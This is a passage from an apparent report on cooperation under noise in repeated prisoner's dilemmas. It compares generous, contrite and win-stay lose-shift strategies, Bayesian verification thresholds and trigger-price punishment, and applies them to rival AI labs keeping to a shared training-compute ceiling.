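| Noise in the participant's gifts | 5.47 | 6.57 |
| Noise in the partner's gifts | 4.60 | 6.30 |

Noise sharply reduced giving to the matching partner but had no significant effect on giving to the generous one. The game's arithmetic helps explain the difference. If an error removes two coins and both players then match exactly, later gifts in that chain stay two coins lower. A partner who adds one coin each time makes up the loss in two moves.

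Participants also thought worse of the matching partner when there was noise, but their opinion of the generous partner hardly changed. Klapwijk and Van Lange argue in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* that generosity helps because it communicates trust. In the coin experiment, the generous program earned about as much as the matching one, and the two players' combined earnings were higher. Van Lange and colleagues nevertheless expect generosity to fail against competitive people who mainly want to finish ahead. They also cite simulations in which a stingy version of tit-for-tat did better once errors affected at least half of the rounds.

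Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play against each other, so they could exploit one another's leniency. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when this happened to their own move but never whether their partner had meant to defect. Depending on the treatment, cooperating gave the partner 1.5 to 4 times what it cost the player.

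When the benefit of cooperating was 4 times the cost, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 66 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in a version without errors. They returned to cooperation after a punishment 32 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent. In a questionnaire, many said they had attributed the first defection to error. The atlas entry on the study by Fudenberg and colleagues lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classifies it as successful.

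The rough formula fits this experiment well once it includes the chance of another round. With a 7/8 chance of continuing and a 1/8 error rate, (7/8)(3/4)(1 − g) must be at least the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, even g = 0 narrowly failed this condition. Permanent defection was the only equilibrium in that treatment and earned the most. In the other three treatments, g could be somewhat above 0.

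| Benefit divided by cost | Ceiling on g from the formula | Players who overlooked a first defection | How far the best cooperative strategy trailed the best exploitative one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 63% | 5.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 66% | 0.2% |

Players overlooked a first defection about two-thirds of the time in all three cases. This rate was far above the ceiling when cooperation was worth least and close to it when cooperation was worth most, and a cheater's advantage shrank as cooperation became more valuable. The exploitative strategies in the last column defect in the first round, which is likely to be forgiven, and then play a lenient strategy. The researchers calculated the payoffs of these strategies by simulation because hardly anyone in the experiment played them.

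Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that players missed the opportunity because it went against their intuitions about cooperation and paid only slightly more. Their participants spent about 90 minutes in a laboratory, meeting a new partner every eight rounds or so. AI labs and governments study the same few rivals for years, so they are more likely to discover how much a rival will overlook.

### When an allowance becomes a budget for cheating

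If a rival knows how much it can get away with, it may routinely take that much. Suppose two labs agree on a limit for training compute, and each decides to ignore apparent overruns of up to 5 percent because its estimates of the other's compute are imprecise. Once both know this, each can plan to use 105 percent of the limit. The margin then no longer absorbs honest errors, since a lab at 105 percent will appear to exceed the margin whenever its rival slightly overestimates its compute.

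The same thing can happen with the number of breaches. If a player ignores the first apparent defection in every ten-round period, a rival can defect once per period and earn 32 points instead of 30, leaving the forgiving player with 27. This allowance at least limits the loss, and it works well while the rival is honest. At a 5 percent error rate, about 91 percent of periods contain no more than one false alarm. But much of the damage from exploitation comes from losing this protection against error. If the rival has deliberately used up the allowance, there is a 37 percent chance that a false alarm in one of the other nine rounds will set off retaliation.

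Under random forgiveness, a rival cannot count on any defection going unpunished. Even if it knows the value of g, it loses on average each time it defects against generous tit-for-tat, provided that g is below the ceiling and no single breach is large enough to decide the race. Random forgiveness is hard to carry out, because a government that has caught an apparent violation would have to let chance decide its response and then defend the result to its own officials and voters. Participants in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues did not seem to randomise much either. They were lenient mostly by looking back over several rounds and waiting for repeated defections, an approach that is easier to explain but also easier to exploit.

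A player can also forgive less with each offence. Suppose a player overlooks the first apparent defection with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. A rival gains 2 points from its first defection and expects to lose 1.5 to retaliation, a net gain of half a point. Its second defection also gains 2 points but brings an expected loss of 2.25. The rival's expected total gain from defecting therefore never exceeds half a point, even though the player starts out more generous than the classical ceiling allows.

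But honest rivals accumulate offences too. With one false alarm every 20 rounds, a blameless rival will have three on its record after about 60 rounds, and the player will forgive the next with a probability of only 1/16. To avoid sliding back into strict tit-for-tat, the player has to clear the record after a period of good behaviour. If it requires 20 clean rounds, an honest rival has only a 36 percent chance of getting through them without a false alarm. Requiring five raises that chance to 77 percent, but it also lets a patient cheat take its half-point profit every six or seven rounds, and the forgiving player loses an average of 2 points each time.

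## Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift: other ways to recover from an error

Generous tit-for-tat ends a run of retaliation by forgiving some apparent defections, which also lets a rival exploit it. Two other rules recover from errors without randomly forgiving defections. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player whose own defection started the retaliation accepts the punishment without retaliating. Under win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, a player repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, whoever was at fault.

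### Standing and the contrite player

Contrite tit-for-tat has to separate justified defections from unjustified ones. The economist Robert Sugden, who proposed the rule in 1986, did this by giving each player a standing, either good or bad. Both players start in good standing. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, set out how standing changes:

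- A player who cooperates is in good standing afterwards.
- A player who defects keeps its good standing only if it was in good standing and its rival was not.
- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its rival is in bad standing. Suppose lab A miscounts and exceeds a compute ceiling, and both labs can see that it did.

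| Round | Lab A | Lab B | In bad standing afterwards | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | A | 5, 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | Nobody | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Nobody | 3, 3 |

B's defection in round 2 is justified, so A has no reason to retaliate. Each lab gets 5 points over the first two rounds instead of 6. Under strict tit-for-tat, each would keep losing half a point a round until another error occurred. If 5 percent of moves go wrong by accident, two contrite players average 2.90 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

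B does not have to work out whether A meant to cheat. A lab that deliberately breaks the limit and then accepts the punishment gets the same payoffs as it would against strict tit-for-tat, so contrition deters a one-off defection just as well.

Student research at Delft University of Technology points the same way. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) found that contrite tit-for-tat scored about as well as a generous version that forgives a fifth of defections. The contrite rule resisted exploiters at every error rate, but the generous rules did so only if cooperation was valuable enough.

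### When only one side saw a defection

The misread chip order from the earlier example is a different kind of error. A cooperated, but B believes A defected, so the two labs' separate records of who is in bad standing now disagree.

| Round | Lab A | Lab B | In bad standing, by A's record | In bad standing, by B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates, but B sees a defection | Cooperates | Nobody | A |
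| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | B | Nobody |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Nobody | A |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | B | Nobody |

Neither A nor B ever appears in bad standing in its own record. Under the rule, a player is contrite only when it knows it is at fault, so neither player is ever contrite. Boerlijst and colleagues traced this sequence and found that the average payoff falls to (T + S)/2, or 2.5 with the standard numbers.

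Further misreadings make the result worse. A contrite player that always knows its own moves and misreads only its rival's never considers itself at fault, so it defects exactly when it last saw its rival defect, as tit-for-tat does. Two such players therefore each earn 2.25 a round in the long run, the same as two tit-for-tat players.

Boyd and Mathew (2021) make the same distinction between the two kinds of error. After an accidental defection, the player at fault can restore cooperation by accepting retaliation, but after a misreading the partners hold different beliefs about what happened. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, which deals with rivals who remember their history differently, describes the political version, in which neither side will apologise because each thinks it is owed an apology.

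Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no finite memory of past moves, however long, can replace standing. When two players have been defecting in turn for a long time, only the one who defected first is in bad standing. Once that first defection has dropped out of the record, the remaining moves do not show which player started.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

With the standard payoffs, 5 and 3 count as good, and 1 and 0 count as bad. A player using win-stay, lose-shift therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different moves. If both labs use this rule, B's misreading of the chip order leads to the following sequence.

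| Round | Lab A | Lab B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates, but B sees a defection | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |

B thinks it was exploited in round 1, so it switches to defection. This exploits A in round 2, so A switches to defection too, while B does well and keeps defecting. Both do badly in round 3, so both return to cooperation. The labs don't have to agree on who started it, because mutual defection gives both a reason to change at the same time.

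Lab A, which did nothing wrong, gets a total of 1 point in rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6, while lab B, which made the mistake, gets its usual 6. After an accidental defection, too, the lab that slipped loses nothing and the other lab loses 5 points. At a 5 percent error rate, two players using the rule average 2.78 points a round, whether the errors are accidents or misreadings.

Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a rival that always defects. It defects, gets 1, changes to cooperation, gets 0 and changes back, for an average of 0.5. The defector averages 3, as much as it would earn from mutual cooperation. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition under which the rule is stable, meaning that no other strategy can do better against it. In this report's notation it is

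T + δP < R + δR

The left side is the payoff from defecting once and then going through a round of mutual defection, and the right side is the payoff from two rounds of cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition requires δ to be greater than 1, which is impossible. If T were 4.5 instead of 5, a δ above 0.75 would be enough. The rule therefore suits rivals who have only a little to gain from cheating.

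Prudent Pavlov, a harsher version of win-stay, lose-shift introduced by Boerlijst and colleagues, returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both accidents and misreadings, and it is stable under a wider range of conditions than the ordinary version. With the standard payoffs, it is stable once δ exceeds about 0.62. But the two players lose 9 points between them for each error, compared with 5 under the ordinary version and 2 when contrite players recover from an accident.

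Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits a rival that never retaliates. A lab using it that exceeded the ceiling by accident and met no response would get a good payoff, so it would keep exceeding the ceiling. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund count this as a strength. In their simulations of evolving populations, it stopped unconditional cooperators from spreading, which would have made room for defectors. Between two rivals, it is a reason to respond to a breach by a lab that uses this strategy.

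Win-stay, lose-shift also needs both players to move at once to recover from an error. If they take turns, a single accident puts two players using it into a cycle where two out of three moves are defections. In the turn-taking game that Zagorsky and colleagues studied, such a pair earned 106.5 points each, barely more than two tit-for-tat players did. Contrite tit-for-tat does well when players take turns, and all of Boerlijst and colleagues' simulations of the turn-taking game ended with contrite players or close variants of them. Labs that wait to see a rival's release before deciding on theirs are closer to taking turns than to moving at once.

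### Which rule does best in company

So far, each rule has been paired only with copies of itself. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift using tournaments, theoretical analysis and simulations in which successful strategies become more common. It found that win-stay, lose-shift was "not robust". A generous version of tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Once the other players had adapted, the contrite version did better because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

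Nowak and Sigmund were mainly comparing win-stay, lose-shift with plain tit-for-tat, in populations where cooperation could become common, which may explain why their conclusion seems to conflict with that verdict. In *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007) later compared the two rules with constant cooperation and constant defection, again with accidental moves but without a contrite player. Win-stay, lose-shift won if the benefit of cooperation was above a critical value, and constant defection won if it was below. Tit-for-tat never won, though its presence lowered the critical value.

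Boerlijst and colleagues simulated competition between the rules, with one move in a thousand going wrong and new strategies appearing at random. They started 100 runs with only constant defectors. When T was 5.5, contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it took over in 79 runs. When T was 3.5, it took over in 71, and win-stay, lose-shift or a close variant did so in 20. Contrite players can establish themselves among defectors as easily as tit-for-tat players can, whereas generous and win-stay, lose-shift players need another strategy to reduce the number of defectors first.

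Contrition also did well in the simulations in *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, another Delft student paper, by Gevers. Simulated players on a grid gained or lost energy by playing their neighbours, died when it ran out and reproduced when they had enough. Gevers made the environment harsher by taking energy from every player at each step. When no energy was taken this way, the variants of tit-for-tat did about equally well. In a very harsh environment with a little noise, the most forgiving strategies did best, including one that forgave 60 percent of defections. Above an error rate of about 5 percent, contrite tit-for-tat beat every other strategy. One explanation Gevers offers is that it copes better with defectors.

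Errors in Gevers's simulation reversed a player's intended move, and both players saw the move actually made. The simulation therefore didn't test particularly unreliable communication, the condition under which Gevers concludes that contrition works best. Wu and Axelrod's noise also consisted of random errors in carrying out a choice, and both players saw the actual move. In this setting, both players know when one has made an error. If the errors had been misreadings instead, the contrite players would have behaved exactly like tit-for-tat players and lost their advantage.

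Rivals can also fail to recover from an error because they choose different remedies. Suppose A uses win-stay, lose-shift, B uses contrite tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident. A does well and defects again, while B punishes it. A then cooperates, but B counts this as only the start of making amends and punishes it once more. A gets a bad payoff and switches back to defection just as B returns to cooperation. The three rounds repeat until another error interrupts them. Boerlijst and colleagues' formula gives each player a long-run average of 2.33, hardly better than the 2.25 of two tit-for-tat players, even though each rule corrects accidents when it meets itself.

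### Matching the remedy to the error

The table gives the average payoff per round when both labs use the same rule. The first two columns assume a 5 percent error rate. In the third, the labs disagree about what the limit means, so B counts everything A does as a breach, and there are no other errors. The last column shows each rule's payoff against a rival that always defects.

| Rule | Accident that both labs see | Move that one lab misreads | Lasting dispute over the limit | Constant defector |
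|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 0.2) | 2.79 | 2.84 | 1.77 | 0.80 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.90 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.25 | 0.50 |

Of the four rules, contrition works best for accidents but doesn't help with misreadings. Generosity works best for misreadings and tolerably for accidents. None of the rules settles a dispute over the limit. Win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.25 in such a dispute only because the labs keep cycling through all four outcomes until they rewrite the limit.

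A lab often knows which kind of error has occurred, at least on its own side. If it finds that it has broken the ceiling by miscounting, it can recover through contrition only if its rival learns of the breach at about the same time. Suppose lab A says nothing and keeps to the ceiling from the next round on, and lab B discovers the breach three rounds later. A believes its later cooperation has already restored its good standing, so B's punishment looks unprovoked and A retaliates. The labs agree that A broke the limit, but they feud because they disagree about whether A had regained good standing. If A discloses the breach at once, both labs date it to the same round, and A can recognise B's response as the punishment it expected.

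Disclosing a breach loses A 3 points, because A gets 0 instead of 3 in the round in which B punishes it. A would lose nothing from a breach that B never discovered. If B does discover it and a feud follows, A loses about 6.3 points at δ = 0.9, counted from the round in which B first retaliates. Ignoring the delay before discovery, A therefore does better to disclose if it thinks B has roughly an even chance or more of finding out. Better monitoring makes disclosure more attractive by raising that chance, and a heavier penalty for concealed breaches would also make it more attractive.

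The lab that bought chips for its customers committed no breach, so it has nothing to confess. It can leave B's retaliation unanswered, as a generous player sometimes would, or it can show B what the chips are used for, which requires evidence that B will accept.

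## Deciding whether a bad signal means cheating

Lab B has just seen an alarming chip order and has to judge how likely it is that lab A cheated. The answer depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand, how often cheating produces such a signal and how often honest conduct does.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is secretly training a larger model. B's monitoring raises an alarm 80 percent of the time when a rival is cheating and 10 percent of the time when it is not. In 1,000 such situations, A would be cheating in 100, which would produce 80 alarms, and honest in 900, which would produce 90. After an alarm, the chance that A is cheating is therefore 80 in 170, or 47 percent.

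The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of cheating are 1 to 9. An alarm is eight times as likely if A is cheating as if it is honest, so it multiplies the odds by eight (the likelihood ratio), giving 8 to 9. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by eight again, giving 64 to 9, or an 88 percent chance of cheating. If B's monitoring had raised no alarm, the chance of cheating would have fallen from 10 percent to 2.4 percent.

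O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applies this formula, known as Bayes' rule, to arms treaties and points out that two rational analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. After one alarm, an analyst who began with a 2 percent suspicion should put the chance of cheating at 14 percent, and one who began at 30 percent should put it at 77 percent. A second independent alarm should raise their estimates to 57 and 96 percent, so that both think cheating is more likely than not.

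### Two alarms from one source

The second alarm raises the chance of cheating that much only if it is independent of the first. If two intelligence agencies report a secret training run but rely on the same informant, the second report adds nothing and the chance of cheating stays at 47 percent. Partial overlap is harder to spot. Suppose the second agency repeats the first one's finding half the time and otherwise checks independently. After a first alarm, it will also raise one 90 percent of the time if A is cheating and 55 percent of the time if A is not. The likelihood ratio of the second alarm falls from 8 to about 1.6, and the chance of cheating rises only to 59 percent.

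Whether 59 percent is enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. In O'Neill's account, a government should accuse its rival when the expected value of accusing is higher than that of staying silent. This means accusing when the probability of cheating exceeds

cost of a wrongful accusation / (cost of a wrongful accusation + cost of letting a violation pass)

If a wrongful accusation does twice as much harm as an unanswered violation, the threshold is two thirds. B should then act on two independent alarms, but not on one alarm or on two that overlap by half. If an unanswered violation does nine times as much harm as a wrongful accusation, the threshold is 10 percent and a single alarm is more than enough.

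### How many indicators it should take

A lab can watch many indicators at once, such as a rival's chip purchases, electricity use and hiring. Suppose it follows ten independent indicators, each of which gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time and detects a real violation half the time. The last column of the table again assumes a 10 percent prior chance of cheating.

| Indicators needed before acting | Wrongful response to an honest rival | Violations caught | Chance of cheating once the rule is met |
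|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 65% | 99.9% | 15% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 99% | 29% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 95% | 60% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 83% | 88% |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 62% | 98% |

A lab that acts on any single indicator will wrongly respond to an honest rival about two-thirds of the time. Requiring three indicators cuts this to 7 percent and still catches about 95 percent of violations, even though each indicator alone misses half of them.

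The worst rule in the table would rank highest if rules were judged by detection rate alone. In 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the American practice of rating verification by its chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill criticises this practice because a government could get a perfect rating by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence. O'Neill recommends plotting how many false alarms a system produces at each detection rate, so that its user can choose a point on the curve.

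The figures in the table also assume that the indicators' false alarms are independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an honest rival is building a large data centre for its customers, and that this sets off each indicator half the time, as cheating would. Each indicator's false-alarm rate rises only from 10 to 12 percent, but the chance of five or more false alarms at once rises from 0.2 to 3.3 percent. Adding indicators or raising the threshold does little to prevent these errors, because the data centre causes most of the remaining false alarms. The lab needs an indicator that responds differently to a customer data centre and a secret training run.

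A cheater that knows the indicators can also try to avoid them. If it cuts its chance of tripping each one from 50 to 30 percent, the three-indicator rule catches 62 percent of violations instead of 95.

### Why better monitoring can leave more doubt

So far the prior chance of cheating has been fixed, but a rival that knows it is likely to be caught has less reason to cheat. O'Neill shows that better monitoring can therefore make an alarm more ambiguous. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is cheating and uses the monitoring described above, so that one alarm raises the chance to 77 percent. B then improves its monitoring until it catches 95 percent of violations and gives false alarms only 5 percent of the time. If this deters A so well that the prior chance of cheating falls to 5 percent, an alarm means a 50 percent chance of cheating, which is the most ambiguous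 result possible.

B is nevertheless much better off, because the chance that A cheats undetected has fallen from 6 percent to 0.25 percent, and the chance of a false alarm from 7 percent to just under 5 percent. O'Neill was answering officials in the Reagan administration who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. He argued that a government should judge a system by the violations it deters and the false alarms it avoids, not by how certain its own analysts feel after an alarm.

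If monitoring deters every violation, then every alarm is false. A lab that punishes only proven cheats and reasons correctly from the evidence would therefore never punish anyone, and its rival could start cheating.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in cartels. The firms in its model agree to restrict output and keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, every firm produces at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then restricts output again.

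In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this. When the price falls below the trigger, they all know weak demand caused it, but they carry out the punishment anyway. If they excused price drops because nobody had cheated, a firm could produce more without risking punishment. Once the others have switched to competitive output, no firm gains by producing less on its own, so the punishment needs no outside enforcement.

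The prisoner's dilemma shows how much punishment this requires. Suppose both labs see the same alarm, which sounds with probability h if one of them defects and with probability f if neither does. After an alarm they both defect for L rounds and then resume cooperation. Let u = 1 − δᴸ, which measures how much of the future the punishment takes up. Cooperation under this arrangement is worth 2/(1 − δ + δfu) more than permanent defection, and a punishment destroys a share u of that advantage. Cheating gains 2 points at once and raises the chance of a punishment by h − f, so the arrangement deters cheating if

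δu(h − 2f) ≥ 1 − δ

With an 80 percent detection rate, 10 percent false alarms and δ = 0.9, one round of punishment is too short to deter cheating, and two rounds are just enough. With two rounds, the labs average 2.71 points a round, with later rounds discounted. Ten rounds of punishment would lower the average to 2.26 and permanent punishment to 2.05, without deterring any more cheating. If the false alarm rate is more than half the detection rate, no punishment of any length works, because cooperation collapses too often to be worth protecting.

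The labs can also choose how much evidence triggers punishment. The next table gives the shortest punishment that deters cheating at δ = 0.9, using the ten indicators from before, which both labs can now see.

| Indicators needed | Violations caught | Rounds of punishment needed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | No length works | – |
| 2 | 99% | 3 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 2 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 83% | 2 | 2.96 |
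| 5 | 62% | 2 | 2.99 |
| 7 | 17% | 10 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 5% | No length works | – |

A rare but longer punishment does slightly better than a frequent short one. The general reason, given by Pearce (1992) and quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), is that if milder punishments follow a wider range of signals, those signals distinguish less well between good and bad behaviour. But the seven-indicator rule lets five violations in six go unpunished. It suits rivals who respond to incentives and can survive an occasional breach. It would be reckless against a rival who intends to cheat regardless, or where one breach could decide the race.

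B usually doesn't know which kind of rival it faces. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models an inspector whose partner may always comply, always violate, or comply only under threat of detection. If the third kind is likely enough, the inspector should set its threshold to deter cheating, as Green and Porter's firms do. Otherwise it should weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule. A threshold slightly too weak to deter sharply lowers the inspector's payoff, so Weissenberger sees a case for some margin of safety.

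Noise also affects how strict the limit should be. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that a cartel that chooses its trigger and punishment well should generally produce more than the output that maximises its joint profit in a single period. Producing more reduces the temptation to cheat, so the cartel needs less punishment. As demand becomes noisier or more firms join, the best output stays the same or rises. For AI labs, this would mean that a moderate ceiling on compute can be better than a very low one if each lab cannot tell accurately what the others are doing.

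Outsiders can easily mistake the punishments for failure. Green and Porter argue that recurring price wars may hold a cartel together, so they do not prove that it keeps collapsing. Two labs that occasionally suspend restraint for a fixed period could likewise be following a working agreement. However, the firms in the model know in advance how long a price war will last, and rivals that have not agreed on a length would have to guess.

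### Longer reviews and wider margins

A player can also wait and judge a series of signals together. In the 1980s the economist Roy Radner analysed review strategies, under which a player counts the bad signals over a fixed period, punishes if there are too many and then starts a new count. Chance errors tend to even out over a long period. Radner showed that very patient players can use long reviews to get close to the result they would achieve with perfect information.

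Suppose B reviews A every 20 rounds and punishes it if there were five or more alarms. As before, B detects 80 percent of cheating and gets a false alarm in 10 percent of honest rounds. An honest rival fails 4 percent of reviews, while one that cheats in half the rounds fails more than 99 percent.

Reviews are much weaker against a rival that cheats once. A single defection raises the chance of failing from 4 to 10 percent, so deterring a 2-point gain takes a penalty of about 36 points, or 18 rounds of mutual defection. If A can see the alarm count, it will know 89 percent of the time that it can defect in the last round without reaching five. B can make this harder by keeping the count secret or ending reviews at random times. A long review also delays the response to serious cheating, which could be fatal in a race that lasts only ten rounds.

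The signals in these examples are either good or bad, but the quantities that rivals care about vary by degree. The political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke applied trigger thresholds to arms competition, where a state can only estimate its rival's weapons. The state tolerates estimates somewhat above the agreed level and retaliates only if they pass a threshold. Suppose B's estimates of A's compute have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 10 percent of the ceiling.

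| A's true compute, as a share of the ceiling | Chance of retaliation with a threshold at 110% | With a threshold at 120% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 2% |
| 105% | 31% | 7% |
| 120% | 84% | 50% |
| 150% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The higher threshold nearly eliminates false alarms and still catches a large violation. Small violations also carry some risk, since using 105 percent of the ceiling roughly triples A's chance of facing retaliation compared with staying at the limit. Whether that deters A depends on how much it gains from the extra 5 percent and how severe the retaliation would be.

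Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, include imperfect intelligence, problems of control and problems of interpretation among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. A margin helps with poor estimates and small lapses of control, but not when two labs count different kinds of training, because their totals may then differ by far more than any sensible margin.

Downs and Rocke also studied how a state should respond to signs of restraint. In the simulations for *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, states tried to influence each other through their actions instead of formal talks. One strategy, cautious reciprocity, answers a rival's cooperative gesture with a smaller one. This limits the loss if the gesture was a trick or was misread, but it also slows the return to full cooperation. The simulations included some bias, and Downs and Rocke remark that a larger bias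 would make tacit bargaining almost impossible. Bias also weakens pooling and reviews, which average out random errors but only make an observer who consistently overestimates its rival more confident in the wrong answer.

### What patience and public signals make possible

Folk theorems describe what sufficiently patient players can achieve in a repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always defecting. Under the basic theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain nearly any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than 1 point. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a version for imperfect public signals in 1994. Under their conditions, patient players can come as close as they like to 3 points each, even though they never see each other's moves directly.

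The main condition is that the signal must change when either player defects, and change differently depending on which player it was. With two players and two moves each, this requires at least three possible readings. An alarm that only indicates that somebody cheated is not enough, but an inspector who reports "no sign of cheating", "probably A" or "probably B" could be enough.

Punishment does much less damage when the labs know who probably cheated. Firms in Green and Porter's model cannot identify a likely cheater, so a false alarm hurts all of them. If two labs respond to an alarm with two rounds of mutual defection, they lose 8 points between them. If the accused lab instead cooperates for two rounds while the other defects, as a contrite player would, they lose only 2, because most of what the accused lab gives up goes to its rival. The rival therefore gains from accusations, so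 neither lab should be able to influence the signal.

The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. It also does not show that AI labs are patient enough, and noisier signals generally require more patience. The chance that the race ends in any given round limits δ, however good the inspectors are.

### When each side has its own evidence

Private signals undermine the trigger. Suppose each lab is sure that the other is cooperating, and B's satellite images then suggest a violation. B should conclude that the images are misleading. A has not seen them and expects cooperation to continue, so if B defects, A will see an unprovoked breach. B therefore does better to ignore the images. But if A knows that B will ignore them, A can cheat safely. The firms in Green and Porter's model avoid this problem because they all see the price fall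 and expect one another to respond.

Michihiro Kandori's 2002 introduction to games with private monitoring explains that the players no longer have a shared history they can use to decide when to punish and when to stop. Each has to infer what the other has seen from its own incomplete record, and the inference becomes more complicated with every round. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) use "misunderstanding" to mean uncertainty about what an adversary has perceived. They point out that research on international cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma has concentrated on public signals, which rule out this kind of uncertainty.

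If each lab independently misreads one move in twenty, then when B receives a false alarm, there is only a 5 percent chance that A received one in the same round. In *Extortion under Uncertainty*, Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) analyse a prisoner's dilemma with such private signals and find that even a little noise prevents a player from exploiting its opponent by guaranteeing itself a higher payoff.

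Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, found that two firms with noisy private signals can still keep to the full cartel output if the signals vary within a small enough range. Other solutions make each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever its rival has seen, so it doesn't need to guess what the rival saw. These solutions are fragile in practice because an indifferent player has no reason to prefer cooperating.

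Communication is a more natural remedy. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, analysed games in which players announce their private signals from time to time. The announcements create a shared record, so a player can recognise a punishment. If B tells A that it has seen an order for a hundred thousand chips, A knows why B might retaliate and can explain the order before B acts.

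The players also need a reason to report honestly. B may keep quiet about an alarm if reporting it would lead both labs to race, or invent one if A would then have to compensate B. An arrangement works best when a player's report does not affect its own payoff, which is easier with a third player who can receive whatever the accused player loses.

### Learning a rival's habits

An explanation is also more convincing if it fits the speaker's record. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) retell a First World War story that Axelrod had quoted. After a German salvo interrupted an informal truce, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet and apologised to the British, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British could believe him because the German infantry had been keeping the peace.

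They built the same reasoning into a program called the Derived Belief Strategy, which works without apologies. It models how the rival responds to each of the four possible outcomes of a round, starting from the assumption that the rival plays tit-for-tat. When the rival has responded to an outcome the same way several times in a row, the program treats that response as a firm rule. If the rival then breaks the rule, the program keeps playing as though the rule still held and counts the violations. One move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the most successful version, the program treats the violations as a real change in the rival's behaviour and starts learning the new pattern.

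The program needs that much tolerance because errors can occur in consecutive rounds. With 10 percent noise, a 200-round game has an 84 percent chance of containing two errors in a row and a 16 percent chance of containing three in a row.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 tournament of 165 programs, with 10 percent noise and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All nine finished in the top 25, and the best came third. The two programs ahead of it each had 19 helper programs that sacrificed their own scores to raise the score of the program they served.

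| | Average score per game | Rank | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Rounds in which it cooperated and the rival defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived Belief Strategy (best version) | 408.0 | 3 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 388.4 | 30 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit-for-tat | 388.2 | 33 | 33% | 20% |

The last two columns cover games against the 105 programs that did not belong to such teams. The Derived Belief Strategy cooperated with others about as successfully as tit-for-two-tats but fell victim to defection less often. Another of Au and Nau's entries also learned the rival's behaviour, but it averaged the rival's past moves without trying to identify errors. It finished around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two.

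The tournament's errors changed the actual move, and with it the payoffs. The rival saw the altered move, but the program that made the error still treated its intended move as the one it had played, so contrition was of little use. The two sides therefore disagreed about what had happened, as they do after a misreading, although a misreading would not have changed the payoffs. The strategy depended on rivals that behaved consistently and on games of 200 rounds to succeed. A lab that has watched a competitor through only a few major training runs has much less to learn from.

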